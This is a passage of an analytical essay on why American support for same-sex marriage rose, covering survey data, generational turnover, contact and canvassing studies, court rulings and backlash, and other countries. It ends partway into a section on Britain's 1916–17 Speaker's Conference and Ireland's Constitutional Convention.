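Since 1988, survey interviewers have asked thousands of Americans about same-sex marriage and recorded their ages. These data allow an estimate of how much generational turnover contributed to the change in opinion, whereas two Swiss referendums gave only an upper limit on its contribution to women's suffrage.

In 1988 the General Social Survey, which academics have run since 1972, asked American adults whether "homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another". Only 11.8 per cent agreed, according to *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023). The survey did not ask again until 2004, when 29.6 per cent agreed (Burge, 2019). Support reached 46.4 per cent in 2010 and 67.5 per cent in 2022. The latest figure in ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed*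 (2025) is 63 per cent.

From 2006 to 2018 the question accidentally left out the word "should", so people could read "have the right to marry" as a question about current law. In 2006 a supporter in a state that banned same-sex marriage could truthfully disagree, and after the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015, an opponent could truthfully agree. The mistake may therefore have exaggerated how fast opinion moved. Rosenfeld had earlier calculated a rise of 1.88 points a year. Using only the original wording, he gets 1.67, still about five times the average for the 504 attitudes he compared. This makes same-sex marriage a poor guide to how quickly opinion normally changes.

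The polling company Gallup found higher support than the General Social Survey in the early years, probably because people answering the survey can also choose "neither agree nor disagree". According to Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025), support was 27 per cent in 1996 and 42 per cent in 2004, and first passed half in 2011. It peaked at 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 65 per cent by May 2026, mostly because Republicans had turned against same-sex marriage.

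### Separating turnover from changed minds

Support can rise through cohort replacement or because living people change their minds, which is intracohort change. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, separate the two with a method that the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989. The method pools the surveys from every year and fits the equation

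support = *a* + *b* × (survey year) + *c* × (birth year).

Here *b* is how much support rises each year among people with the same birth year, and *c* is how much more supportive people are, within any one survey, than those a year older. Over a whole period,

changed minds = *b* × (years elapsed)

turnover = *c* × (rise in the average birth year of adults).

The sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach applied this method to the years from 1988 to 2010 in *Public Opinion Quarterly* (2012). She found that turnover accounted for only about a third of the rise. By Burge's figures, support rose 34 points over those 22 years, so about 11 points came from turnover and 23 from changed minds. The average birth year of American adults rose by about 20 years in that time, so Baunach's result implies that *b* was about one point a year and *c* a little over half a point. At that value of *c*, people in any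 one survey were about 11 points more supportive than those 20 years older.

Baunach's 2010 figures came from the faulty question, though Rosenfeld thinks the missing word had only a modest effect. The method also cannot separate the effect of events from the effect of ageing, since a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. But if ageing makes people more conservative, as many assume, it would have lowered support, and events must have changed even more minds than *b* suggests. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) also found that Americans over 60 change their attitudes, contrary to the stereotype.

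Support for same-sex marriage among Americans born between 1928 and 1945 rose from 17 per cent in 2003 to 31 per cent in 2013, according to The Society Pages' *same sex different attitudes*. Nobody can join that generation, and deaths could explain a rise of that size only if opponents had died much faster than supporters of the same age, so some of its members probably changed their minds.

Other studies have found a similar pattern. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which used answers from 13,483 people between 1988 and 2018, attributes the rise mainly to changes that affected all ages. Kranjac and Wagmiller studied a different question, whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong, because the General Social Survey had asked it since 1973. They found that changed minds again contributed more than generational turnover between 2002 and 2018. Keleher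 and Smith, who studied the same question up to 2004, considered both substantial.

### Following the same people

All these estimates of changed minds are inferences from averages, because each survey used a new sample. In a panel study, researchers interview the same people again, so they can identify who changed their minds.

Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) used panels from the General Social Survey in which people gave three interviews over about four years, between 2006 and 2014. When someone's answer changed in the second interview, the third answer should resemble the second if the person had really changed their mind, but move back towards their usual view if the second answer reflected a passing mood or carelessness. Kiley and Vaisey found that on most questions people moved back. Most adults seem to have settled opinions, so public opinion on most subjects changes largely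 because younger generations replace older ones. Gay rights was one of the few subjects on which many adults changed their views and kept the new ones.

Another panel study, described in Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage*, found no statistically significant overall change. The Rice University sociologists Michael Emerson and Laura Essenberg compared the answers the same Americans gave in 2006 and 2012, and thought that positions were hardening. If their panel was typical, the national rise in support in those years must have come mostly from young people reaching adulthood. But Lee and Mutz (2018) followed a nationally representative panel from 2008 to 2016 and found that people became more supportive. Together with Kiley and Vaisey's results and Baunach's decomposition, this is good evidence that many Americans changed their minds, though the conflict between the panels makes it harder to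 say how many.

The United States may also be unusual. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* compares changes in beliefs across many countries over up to four decades. In its analysis, a simple model in which opinion changes only as new generations replace older ones can reproduce most of the steady change in whether people think homosexuality is justifiable. That is a reason not to assume that acceptance elsewhere will spread as fast as it did among Americans, though the model's good fit does not prove that nobody changed their mind.

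### Knowing someone gay

In March 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans who had come to support same-sex marriage why they had changed their minds. About a third said they knew someone who was gay. A quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. That same month Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio, announced that he had reversed his position after his son came out to him as gay, as KCUR (2013) reports.

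People are not always good judges of why they changed their minds. Gay people also choose whom to tell, and someone who has heard a cousin make jokes about gay men will probably tell a different cousin first. Because tolerant people hear first, those who know a gay person would be more tolerant on average even if knowing one changed nobody's opinion.

Gregory Herek and John Capitanio (1996) interviewed the same Americans twice, about a year apart, and found that contact and attitudes influenced each other. People who already knew someone gay became more favourable, and people who were already favourable were more likely to report such contact later. Lee and Mutz's panel also allowed a comparison of people's views before and after they met or learned about someone gay. They concluded that increased contact raised support, as did declining religious belief and rising levels of education. Still,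 a panel cannot fully isolate the effect of contact, because a gay person may choose to come out to a colleague who is already becoming more tolerant for some other reason.

Relatives are better evidence than friends because people don't choose their relatives. Portman would have had a gay son whatever his politics. But a son can wait to come out until his father seems ready to hear it, or never tell him.

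### AIDS and coming out

Contact could change national opinion only if large numbers of gay people let others know they were gay. Raquel Fernández, Sahar Parsa and Martina Viarengo suggest in *Coming Out in America* (2019) that AIDS prompted many to do so. Before the epidemic, a gay man could avoid a lot of trouble by keeping quiet. Once his friends were dying, silence did much more harm, because the sick needed treatment and research money, and few politicians would provide either without public pressure. Gay people organised, and by the 1992 presidential election their rights had become a national political issue.

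To test this, Fernández and her colleagues compared how opinion changed in states with more and less AIDS. Approval of same-sex relationships rose more where the epidemic was worse. They estimate that if the low-AIDS states had suffered as badly as the high-AIDS ones, approval there would have risen 50 per cent more between the 1970s and the 1990s.

The timing fits reasonably well. Keleher and Smith report that between 70 and 78 per cent of Americans called sex between adults of the same sex "always wrong" in every survey from 1973 to 1991, a period that includes the first decade of the AIDS epidemic. By 2004, 57 per cent did. This suggests that gay people gained little sympathy from the disease itself at first, and that opinion improved only after they had become a visible political force. But Fernández and her colleagues call their evidence on the 1992 election suggestive. The states with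 the most AIDS also included New York and California, whose large cities might have become more tolerant faster anyway.

If this explanation is right, the AIDS epidemic contributed a good deal to one of the fastest moral changes on record. No campaigner would have chosen this way of changing public opinion, and many of the people who came out because of the epidemic died before they could marry.

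### Television and a change of message

Gay people also became more visible to Americans who did not know any, or did not know that they did. Ellen DeGeneres, the star of a popular comedy, came out in 1997, and *Roseanne* and *Friends* had gay characters. Kranjac and Wagmiller list these among the likely reasons for the change in opinion, along with a shift in public debate from religion and morality to civil rights. They cite experiments in which people became more accepting of marriage rights after reading appeals that challenged the idea that gay rights are an inherently religious issue. A believer who sees the issue this way can keep his view of what is sinful without wanting the law to enforce it. The effect of television is harder to assess, because people who dislike gay characters can avoid shows that include them.

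Campaigners came to think they were talking about rights too much. In November 2008 California's voters approved Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in the state, by 52 per cent to 48. Freedom to Marry, a national campaign group, and its allies then studied why they kept losing. When asked, straight voters usually said that people like themselves married for love and commitment, but many said that gay couples wanted to marry for rights and benefits, which was what the campaign had been telling them. Freedom to Marry began to put more emphasis on commitment, with advertisements in which couples and their parents talked about their families.

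In 2012, after losing almost every earlier state vote, supporters of same-sex marriage won in Maine, Maryland and Washington State, and defeated a proposed ban in Minnesota. It is hard to tell how much their new emphasis on commitment rather than rights contributed, because national support had also grown by several points since 2008, President Obama had endorsed same-sex marriage that May, and all four states were fairly liberal. Both appeals may also have been useful, since religious voters may have tolerated marriages they disapproved of because of the argument from rights, while undecided voters may have needed to hear that gay couples wanted to marry for the same reasons they had.

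### Conversations on the doorstep

After Proposition 8, volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center began visiting people who had probably voted for it. The volunteers asked these voters about their reasons and talked about their own lives as well. In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a study of these visits by Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and the political scientist Donald Green. They reported that one conversation of about 20 minutes made voters more supportive of same-sex marriage. When the canvasser was gay, the effect seemed to last for most of a year. If true, this would have been very strong evidence that contact changes minds, because chance, rather than voters' existing tolerance, had determined who met a gay canvasser.

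David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to run a similar study but could not get nearly as many people to take part. In May 2015, with Peter Aronow, they showed that LaCour's data looked suspiciously like the results of an existing national survey. The polling firm that had supposedly done the work said it knew nothing about the project. Green, who had not collected the data, asked for a retraction, and *Science* retracted the article that month. LaCour admitted misdescribing his funding and the payments to participants but stood by his findings.

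Broockman and Kalla then ran a genuine trial in Miami, where canvassers talked to some voters about prejudice against transgender people and to others, as a comparison, about recycling. They reported in *Science* (2016), based on 501 voters, that the conversations about prejudice took about ten minutes and reduced it for at least three months. These conversations worked whether or not the canvasser was transgender, so meeting a transgender person was not essential.

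In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three more experiments, with nearly 7,000 voters, on attitudes towards transgender people and unauthorised immigrants. The conversations had small effects that lasted at least four months when canvassers listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters. The researchers detected no effect when canvassers only made arguments.

These trials did not test views on same-sex marriage, about which most people had already heard a great deal. Canvassers also reached only a tiny share of voters, so canvassing cannot explain the national rise in support. But millions of gay people had similar conversations with relatives and colleagues, who had far more reason to listen to them than to a stranger at the door.

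### Republicans change back

In 1988 Republicans and Democrats opposed same-sex marriage in similar numbers. The parties had begun to diverge by 1996, when Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to support it, according to ABC News. In Gallup's polls, Republican support rose from 22 per cent in 2004 to 55 per cent in 2021 and 2022. It then fell to 49 per cent in 2023, 46 in 2024, 41 in 2025 and 37 in 2026, about the same as in 2015. Democratic support was 87 per cent in 2026, 50 points higher than Republican support.

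Generational turnover cannot explain an 18-point fall in Republican support in four years. Nor can contact with gay people, since Republicans presumably know as many as they did in 2022. In *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026), Gallup senior editor Jeffrey Jones says the 2024 presidential campaign could have been part of the reason. But the fall began earlier. Semafor's *Support for same-sex marriage plateaus in US* (2024) notes that it followed the 2022 midterm campaign, when many conservatives attacked LGBTQ material in schools and the media. Republicans may have connected same-sex marriage with newer disputes, especially over transgender people, on which their party's leaders had taken a clear side. Some of the fall could also reflect changes in who identifies as Republican.

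Each year's Republican figure is uncertain because the sample is small. Gallup (2024) interviewed about 1,000 people, only some 280 of them Republicans, so chance alone could easily move the result by five or six points. Chance is a much less likely explanation for four consecutive falls totalling 18 points. Yet a far larger survey by the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), which interviewed 22,111 adults online in 2025, found no such fall. PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026) puts Republican support at 49 per cent, up from 34 per cent in 2015. Both organisations found a modest national decline after 2022, so they differ mainly on how much of it came from Republicans. Independents may have contributed more than Gallup's account suggests, because their support in its polls dropped from 76 to 67 per cent between 2025 and 2026 alone.

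In PRRI's results, support for same-sex marriage among Americans over 65 rose from 41 per cent in 2015 to 61 per cent in 2025. Everyone in that group in 2025 had been at least 55 ten years earlier, when support was only 48 per cent even among people aged 50 to 64. So many of them must have changed their minds, well after most of the arguments about marriage had become familiar. Over the same decade, support among adults under 30 fell from 71 per cent to 67 per cent.

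Megan Brenan, another Gallup editor, expects younger people to decide where opinion goes next. In Gallup's 2025 poll, about six in ten Republicans under 50 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 36 per cent of those over 50, so the decline in Republican support could eventually reverse as younger Republicans replace older ones. PRRI's figures give less reason to count on generational change. The gap in support between the youngest and oldest adults shrank from 30 points in 2015 to 6 in 2025, so replacing the old with the young would hardly move the national average.

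## Courts and same-sex marriage: leading or following opinion?

In 1970 Richard Baker and Michael McConnell applied for a marriage licence in Minneapolis, and the clerk turned them down. They took their case to the US Supreme Court, which dismissed it in 1972 with a single sentence saying that it raised no substantial question of federal law. In 2015 the same court ruled that the Fourteenth Amendment required every state to let same-sex couples marry. The amendment had not changed since 1972, but public opinion had changed a great deal. Some state judges, however, had ruled for same-sex couples when most Americans still opposed letting them marry, so judges were not always following the public.

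### From Hawaii to Obergefell

In 1993 Hawaii's highest court held that refusing licences to same-sex couples looked like sex discrimination, since the state would let a woman marry a man but not another woman. The court sent the case back for a trial at which the state would have to show a compelling reason for its rule. The state lost the trial in 1996, but before any same-sex couple could marry, voters amended the state constitution to let the legislature reserve marriage for opposite-sex couples.

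In 1996, before the outcome was known, Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act by 342 votes to 67 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate. No state yet allowed same-sex couples to marry. The Act let states ignore same-sex marriages from other states and defined marriage, for federal purposes, as the union of a man and a woman.

Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriage after its highest court ruled in favour of it, four to three, in November 2003. Thirteen states wrote bans into their constitutions the next year, and by 2012 about thirty had done so. Iowa's supreme court unanimously legalised same-sex marriage in 2009, and voters removed three of the judges in 2010.

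In June 2013, the Supreme Court struck down the federal definition of marriage by five votes to four in a case brought by Edith Windsor. When her wife, Thea Spyer, died in 2009, the government had charged Windsor $363,053 in estate tax that a man's widow would not have owed. The decision left state bans on same-sex marriage in place, but lower federal judges soon applied its reasoning to them. Eskridge (2021), in *Marriage Equality's Lessons*, counts 35 states with same-sex marriage by January 2015. State supreme courts had legalized it in five of them, and legislatures or voters in 11. The other 19 began allowing it after federal court orders, all within about a year and a half.

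One federal appeals court disagreed. In November 2014 it upheld the bans in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, largely because it thought the question belonged to voters. The Supreme Court heard the appeals together as *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Watermark Out News' *11 years after Obergefell, marriage equality remains under scrutiny* (2026) recounts that James Obergefell and his dying partner, John Arthur, had flown from Ohio to Maryland on a medically equipped plane to marry. Ohio would not recognise Obergefell as the surviving spouse on Arthur's death certificate. April DeBoer and Jayne Rowse, from Michigan, could not both become legal parents of the children they were raising. On 26 June 2015 the Court ruled for the couples, again by five votes to four.

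Judges brought same-sex marriage to 39 of the 50 states, if the last 15 are added to Eskridge's count. The state judges in Hawaii and Massachusetts were well ahead of national opinion. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in 2015, most Americans supported same-sex marriage, but the Court still overruled local majorities in parts of the South.

### Attempts to overturn the ruling

In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the Court should also reconsider *Obergefell*, although the majority said its decision concerned only abortion. That December Congress passed the Respect for Marriage Act, with the support of 39 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. The act repealed the Defense of Marriage Act and requires the federal government and every state to recognise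 a marriage that was valid where the couple married. It does not require states to issue licences, so if the Court overruled *Obergefell*, a state could again refuse to license same-sex marriages. It would still have to recognise the marriages of couples who married in a state that allowed it, such as Maryland.

Opponents of same-sex marriage are still trying to have Obergefell overturned. Kim Davis, a former Kentucky clerk who had refused to issue licences to same-sex couples, asked the Court to revisit the ruling, but it declined her appeal without comment, according to The Advocate's *Marriage equality turns 11 as conservatives renew their attacks* (2026). In December 2025 Dianne Hensley, a justice of the peace in Texas, filed another suit arguing that it should be overruled. Gaffney and Lewis, in *Protecting Marriage Equality in the New Year*, see no sign of a majority on the Court for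 doing so, though they support same-sex marriage and may be hopeful. A coalition of 47 conservative organisations is also campaigning for a reversal, with a strategy that The Advocate's *Jim Obergefell* describes as shifting attention from the rights of adults to the interests of children. Miller (2026), in *Obergefell v. Hodges Should Be Overturned*, makes the older complaint of judicial activism. None of these efforts had succeeded by the ruling's eleventh anniversary in June 2026.

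### Other countries

When Thailand's marriage law took effect in January 2025, same-sex couples could marry in 38 countries, counting Taiwan. Watermark Out News' *Japanese Supreme Court to consider marriage equality* (2026) also includes Nepal, where couples have registered marriages under an interim court order. Parliaments legalized same-sex marriage in most of western Europe, and Irish voters approved it in a referendum. Courts required it in Austria, Slovenia and several Latin American countries.

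In November 2025 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled for two Polish men who had married in Berlin and wanted Poland to recognise their marriage. Member states must now recognise same-sex marriages that EU citizens contract in another member state while living there, but they need not allow such marriages at home. The Respect for Marriage Act would leave America with a similar arrangement if Obergefell were overturned.

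Japan's courts have gone further than its politicians. Same-sex couples began suing the government in 2019, and in five of six appeals the high courts found their exclusion from marriage unconstitutional. The sixth ruling, from a Tokyo panel in November 2025, upheld the law and left any change to parliament. All six rulings refused damages, according to Jiji Press' *Верховный суд Японии рассмотрит в полном составе дела о конституционности запрета* (2026), and even the couples who won still could not marry. The Supreme Court sent all the cases to its full bench of 15 judges in March 2026 and should rule in 2027. A Japanese court has also recognised a same-sex marriage performed in France, which could set a precedent, according to lawyers cited in CNA's *Japan court recognises overseas same-sex marriage in first-of-its-kind ruling, lawyers say* (2026).

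The Tokyo panel's deference to parliament would be easier to defend if parliament reflected public opinion. Global Voices' *Denied by the State, demanded by the streets* (2026) reports that two newspaper polls in 2023, one by a conservative paper and one by a liberal paper, found 66 and 72 per cent support for same-sex marriage. A Japanese ruling for the couples would therefore follow public opinion, even though the governing party still opposes same-sex marriage.

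### Did the rulings provoke a backlash?

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg (2023) argues in the third edition of *The Hollow Hope* that reformers expect too much of courts, because judges have little power to enforce their rulings and produce social change only under conditions that usually include political support. Dorf (2015), in *Can the SCOTUS Bring About Social Change w/r/t SSM?*, summarises Rosenberg's view of whether courts can bring about such change as "mostly not". Rosenberg's best-known example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools. Ten years later, only about 1 per cent of black children in the South went to school with white children. That share rose quickly only after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which allowed the government to withhold money from segregated schools. Rosenberg also blamed the early rulings for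 same-sex marriage for provoking the state bans.

Court rulings on schools are harder to enforce than rulings on marriage, though. Desegregation needed thousands of hostile officials to redraw districts and reassign pupils, and they could delay for years, whereas a marriage licence needs only one clerk. When the clerk Kim Davis refused to issue any licences in 2015, a federal judge jailed her for five days, and her deputies issued them.

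Michael Klarman, a legal historian at Harvard, finds that litigation over same-sex marriage both provoked a backlash and sped up change. He has argued that a ruling too far ahead of opinion mobilises opponents and leaves moderate politicians without a position they can defend. Harvard Law School's *The courts and public opinion* notes that he wrote about the political damage the Massachusetts decision did in the 2004 elections, including the presidential race. But he also thinks the lawsuits got people talking about same-sex marriage when hardly any politician would raise it. A reviewer of his 2012 book in The New York Review of Books found him sceptical of litigation even though he considered widespread recognition "inevitable". In 2015 History News Network published an interview with him under the headline *Why Liberals Shouldn’t Worry About a Backlash to the Same-Sex Marriage Ruling*.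 One might expect such reassurance, since most of the public by then agreed with the judges.

A critic in The American Prospect rejects what he calls the "countermobilization myth", the idea that victories in court provoke more opposition than other victories do. Events in Maine support him. The legislature legalised same-sex marriage in 2009 without a court order, and voters repealed the law before it took effect. *Community in Conflict* goes further, arguing that the long fight had constructive effects because people who disagreed about the Constitution still had to argue within shared rules.

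Much of the disagreement comes from using "backlash" for two different things. One meaning is a change in opinion, where a ruling makes people more hostile to same-sex marriage. National surveys show little sign of this. Charles Anthony Smith and his colleagues surveyed more than 2,400 people in June 2013 and found no such backlash, according to UC Irvine's *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*. The other meaning is a change in what opponents do. Most Americans already opposed same-sex marriage in 2004, so state bans could pass without any voter becoming more hostile. The Massachusetts ruling gave opponents a reason to hold votes they could have won at any time. Klarman is therefore probably right about the political effects, and his critics are probably right about opinion. The political damage was real because a constitutional ban outlasts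 the majority that passed it, and in most of these states federal judges had to remove it.

Taiwan had an even sharper conflict between judges and voters. Its constitutional court ruled in 2017 that same-sex couples must be able to marry and gave parliament two years to act. In a 2018 referendum, 72 per cent voted to restrict marriage in the civil code to a man and a woman. Parliament obeyed the court by passing a separate law in 2019. In government surveys, support for same-sex marriage then rose from 37 per cent in 2018 to about 61 per cent in 2022. Some of that rise might have come without the court, but the ruling did not turn the public against same-sex marriage for long.

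### Does changing the law change minds?

Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 Americans several times between March and late July 2015, before and after Obergefell. People's own views of same-sex marriage did not reliably change, but their estimates of how many *other* Americans supported it jumped just after the ruling, among liberals and conservatives alike, and were still higher weeks later. In an experiment before the ruling, with 1,673 other people, the researchers told some participants that experts expected the Court to rule for same-sex marriage and told the rest that experts expected a ruling against it. Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports that the first group gave higher estimates of public support. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed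 Perception of Norms* reports that this group's own attitudes also became somewhat more favourable.

The panel is better evidence of what a real ruling does, though five months may be too short to see opinions change. People's beliefs about what others think can matter even if their own views don't change, because someone who thinks the neighbours approve may stop objecting aloud, and a gay colleague may find it easier to come out.

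People may have been responding to the celebrations rather than to the Court. In 2022 Paluck's research group was following 3,000 people's views on abortion when someone leaked the draft of the Dobbs decision. Their own opinions again did not change, but they now thought that more Americans supported legal abortion, a shift in the opposite direction from the ruling. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports that this shift was half the size of the one after Obergefell. The researchers suggest that people infer what others think from the public reaction to a ruling, which in 2022 included large protests. If so, a court cannot establish a new norm just by issuing a ruling.

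Other researchers did find changes in personal attitudes. Flores and Barclay, in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, used a panel that spanned the Supreme Court's 2013 decisions. In states that legalised same-sex marriage between November 2012 and July 2013, 47 per cent of initial opponents changed their minds, compared with 24 per cent in states where it remained illegal, according to GayCalgary. Some people in both groups had probably answered carelessly the first time, so only the difference of 23 points could be due to the law. Even that may be too high, since opponents in states like Maryland and Washington may have been less firmly opposed initially. But the result is hard to reconcile with a large backlash.

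*Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) analysed about a million responses over 12 years. The researchers measured explicit bias by asking respondents how they felt about gay people, and implicit bias by how quickly they paired words such as "gay" and "bad". Both kinds were already falling, and fell faster after a state legalised same-sex marriage. In the 15 states that had not done so before Obergefell, bias rose after the ruling. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, told Inverse that he suspected the rise had since faded.

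This is not clear evidence that people accept a change their own state makes and resent one imposed from outside. The other group contains 35 states, the same number as in Eskridge's count, and federal judges had imposed same-sex marriage on 19 of the states he counted. If the two lists match, more than half of the states that supposedly chose the change had it imposed on them. The 15 holdouts may have reacted badly because they were more conservative. Hehman suggests, in a statement from McGill University (2019), that support there had not yet reached a tipping point, and he allows that attitudes and laws may each affect the other.

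Europe offers more variation, because countries recognised same-sex couples at different times. Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Do Laws Shape Attitudes?*, used surveys of more than 325,000 people in 32 countries between 2002 and 2016. The surveys asked whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

agreement = *b* × law + country + year + country's own trend + other characteristics.

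Here "law" is 1 where same-sex couples could marry or register a partnership and 0 otherwise, so *b* is the change in agreement that came with the law. The country term removes lasting differences between countries such as Sweden and Poland. The year term removes changes common to all of Europe, and the trend removes any steady rise already under way in a country.

Before these adjustments, people in countries with such laws were 40 percentage points more likely to agree. Allowing for personal characteristics, national wealth and other gay rights laws reduced the gap to 9.8 points, and the full equation reduced it to 3.5. Nearly all of the original gap therefore arose because countries that were already tolerant were more likely to pass these laws. The remaining 3.5 points could be an effect of the laws. Attitudes to immigrants did not change at the same time, which makes a general shift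 towards liberal views a less likely explanation.

Even the 3.5-point gain is uncertain. It disappears if the equation leaves out each country's own trend, and some tests suggest that opinion in the reforming countries was diverging before the laws passed. The gain also seems to have faded after about two years. Aksoy and colleagues say the laws can explain 35 per cent of Europe's ten-point rise in agreement, but only 13 of the countries they list adopted a law during the period, so the share for Europe as a whole must be smaller. They also found the largest effects among conservative groups in countries with less gender equality. *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality*, which used surveys from 1989 to 2014 and included countries outside Europe, found instead that partnership laws affected only people who were already supportive.

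If laws do shape attitudes, they can make them worse as well as better. Aksoy and colleagues cite research by Kenny and Patel, who found that when countries made homosexuality illegal, people became less willing to have a gay neighbour.

### What a judge's reasons can add

In court, each side has to answer the other and the judge has to give reasons that the losers can examine, whereas campaigners can use whatever message wins votes, as Freedom to Marry did when it turned from rights to commitment. At a 2009 hearing on California's ban, the judge asked the lawyer defending it how same-sex marriage would harm the state's interest in procreation, and the lawyer said he did not know. One of his two witnesses at the trial, David Blankenhorn, conceded that America would be more true to its ideals on the day it allowed same-sex marriage. He still opposed it, but he publicly changed his mind in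 2012. In DeBoer and Rowse's case in Michigan, a sociologist testified that children did worse with gay parents. The judge examined the research behind the claim and rejected it as unbelievable.

A court also has to hear people whom politicians can ignore. The Supreme Court dismissed Baker and McConnell's case in one sentence in 1972, but no legislature at the time would have responded to them at all. In Hawaii, three couples sued and made the state give reasons for limiting marriage to opposite-sex couples, a rule that few people had ever thought needed explaining.

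But legal reasoning could not settle what marriage is for. The Fourteenth Amendment does not mention marriage, so before the judges could say whether excluding same-sex couples was unequal treatment, they had to decide which differences between couples mattered. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion in Obergefell relied heavily on the dignity and importance of marriage. First Things' *How Obergefell Failed* calls it less a legal argument than "an ode to the wonders of matrimony". Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, told supporters of same-sex marriage to celebrate their victory but not the Constitution, which in his view had nothing to do with it. Even if Kennedy was right about marriage, his moral premise came from outside the law, and by 2015 much of the country had already accepted it.

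The premise also needed five votes. President Reagan chose Kennedy, who wrote the opinion and cast the deciding vote, only after his first two choices for the seat failed. The duty to give reasons does not guarantee good reasons either. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), eight of the nine justices upheld forced sterilisation.

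## Two changes in which a body was convened

In two of the reforms described so far, the government appointed people to consider what the law should be. A British conference on electoral reform recommended votes for some women in 1917, and an Irish convention on the constitution recommended same-sex marriage in 2013. Both recommendations became law. These reforms are exceptions to the general pattern of undirected change, though it is unclear how much the deliberation contributed to either.

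### The Speaker's Conference, 1916 to 1917

The British government was mainly worried about soldiers who had lost the vote by going to war. Even before 1914, residence and property rules had kept about 40 per cent of men from voting, according to UK Parliament's *Setting Up the Speaker's Conference*. The Commons could not agree on a remedy, because any change to the register reopened old quarrels, including whether women should vote. Walter Long, the minister in charge of local government, suggested an all-party conference. James Lowther, the Speaker of the Commons, agreed to chair it without much enthusiasm. He was to seek agreement on who should vote, how to register them, how to redraw constituencies, and how to run and pay for elections.

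Lowther chose 32 members of the two Houses, all men. UK Parliament's *Members of the Speaker's Conference* counts about 17 supporters of women's suffrage and 10 opponents, with the others undecided or unclear. When three opponents left in December, Lowther replaced them with supporters, according to UK Parliament's *Votes for Women at the Speaker's Conference*. The members met in private 26 times. Lowther told them that they were not a debating society and had to find a way forward. He took the easier subjects first and put off women's suffrage for as long as he could, so that by the time the members discussed it, they had already reached a good deal of agreement that they stood to lose.

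The Speaker's Conference voted on women's suffrage on 10 and 11 January 1917. *Votes for Women and the Speaker's Conference on Electoral Reform 1916-17* (Takayanagi, 2017) reconstructs the votes from the notes of Willoughby Dickinson, a Liberal MP and the most dedicated suffragist present. Members favoured some measure of women's suffrage by 15 to 6, but rejected equal terms with men by 12 to 10. They then voted on age limits, approving 30 by 11 to 8 and 35 by 12 to 3. Finally, Dickinson proposed giving the vote to women who occupied property or whose husbands did, and won by 9 to 8. The Conference's report left the choice between 30 and 35 open. Another member later recalled that Long settled it at a drafting meeting, where he said "This is rubbish", struck out 35 and wrote in 30.

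Nobody kept a formal record of the discussions, and in 1998 a minister told the House of Lords that his officials could not trace any of the Conference's papers (Hansard, 1998). Most of the arguments are therefore lost, and what survives looks more like bargaining than moral inquiry. Lowther later explained that a minimum age of 30 for women was the nearest they could get to equal numbers of male and female voters. That is a reason to limit how many women could vote, but it doesn't explain why a woman of 29 was less fit to vote than a man of 21. The Spectator (1917) questioned why an age limit should apply to one sex only. The vote of 15 to 6 was roughly what members' earlier views would have predicted, so there is little sign that the discussion converted many of them. They did not claim to have settled the principle, and their resolution described only the most practical form of women's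 suffrage if Parliament decided to accept it.

H. H. Asquith, who had resisted women's suffrage for years as prime minister, moved in March 1917 that Parliament legislate along the Conference's lines. In his speech, printed in Hansard's *Mr Speaker's Services*, he said that the Conference's members had passed 34 of their 37 resolutions unanimously. Nearly all had come from "give and take", he said, and Parliament should treat them as parts of one compromise. The members had been divided on women's suffrage. Asquith had changed his own mind about it, but for reasons unrelated to the Conference. He argued that the country could not have fought the war without women's work, and that women deserved to be heard on the questions about their employment that Parliament would soon have to settle. He was also relieved that the militants had stopped, since nobody could now accuse him of giving in to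 violence.

Suffragists had lobbied the members throughout but had no vote in their decisions. Several scorned the result, and one objected in a press report, *Women's Franchise*, that women in their twenties had done some of the finest war work. Millicent Fawcett supported the scheme anyway. She told the new prime minister, David Lloyd George, that she would "greatly prefer an imperfect scheme that can pass" to a perfect one that could not, according to UK Parliament's *The Burning Question*.

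Takayanagi thinks the Act of 1918 could not have happened without the Conference. She may well be right about that Act, since no government had been willing to act on the Commons' earlier votes in principle. The Conference attached women's suffrage to reforms that every party needed and gave former opponents like Asquith a respectable way to concede. Even so, the crucial vote on women's suffrage passed by only one, and a different choice of replacement members in December could have reversed the result.

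### Ireland's Constitutional Convention

The Irish Convention also began with a disagreement that politicians wanted to get past. In 2011 the Labour Party, which had promised same-sex marriage, formed a coalition with the larger Fine Gael, which had not. Walsh explains in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment* (2020) that the two parties agreed to set up a convention partly to manage this difference. They gave it eight subjects, including the voting age, the electoral system and blasphemy.

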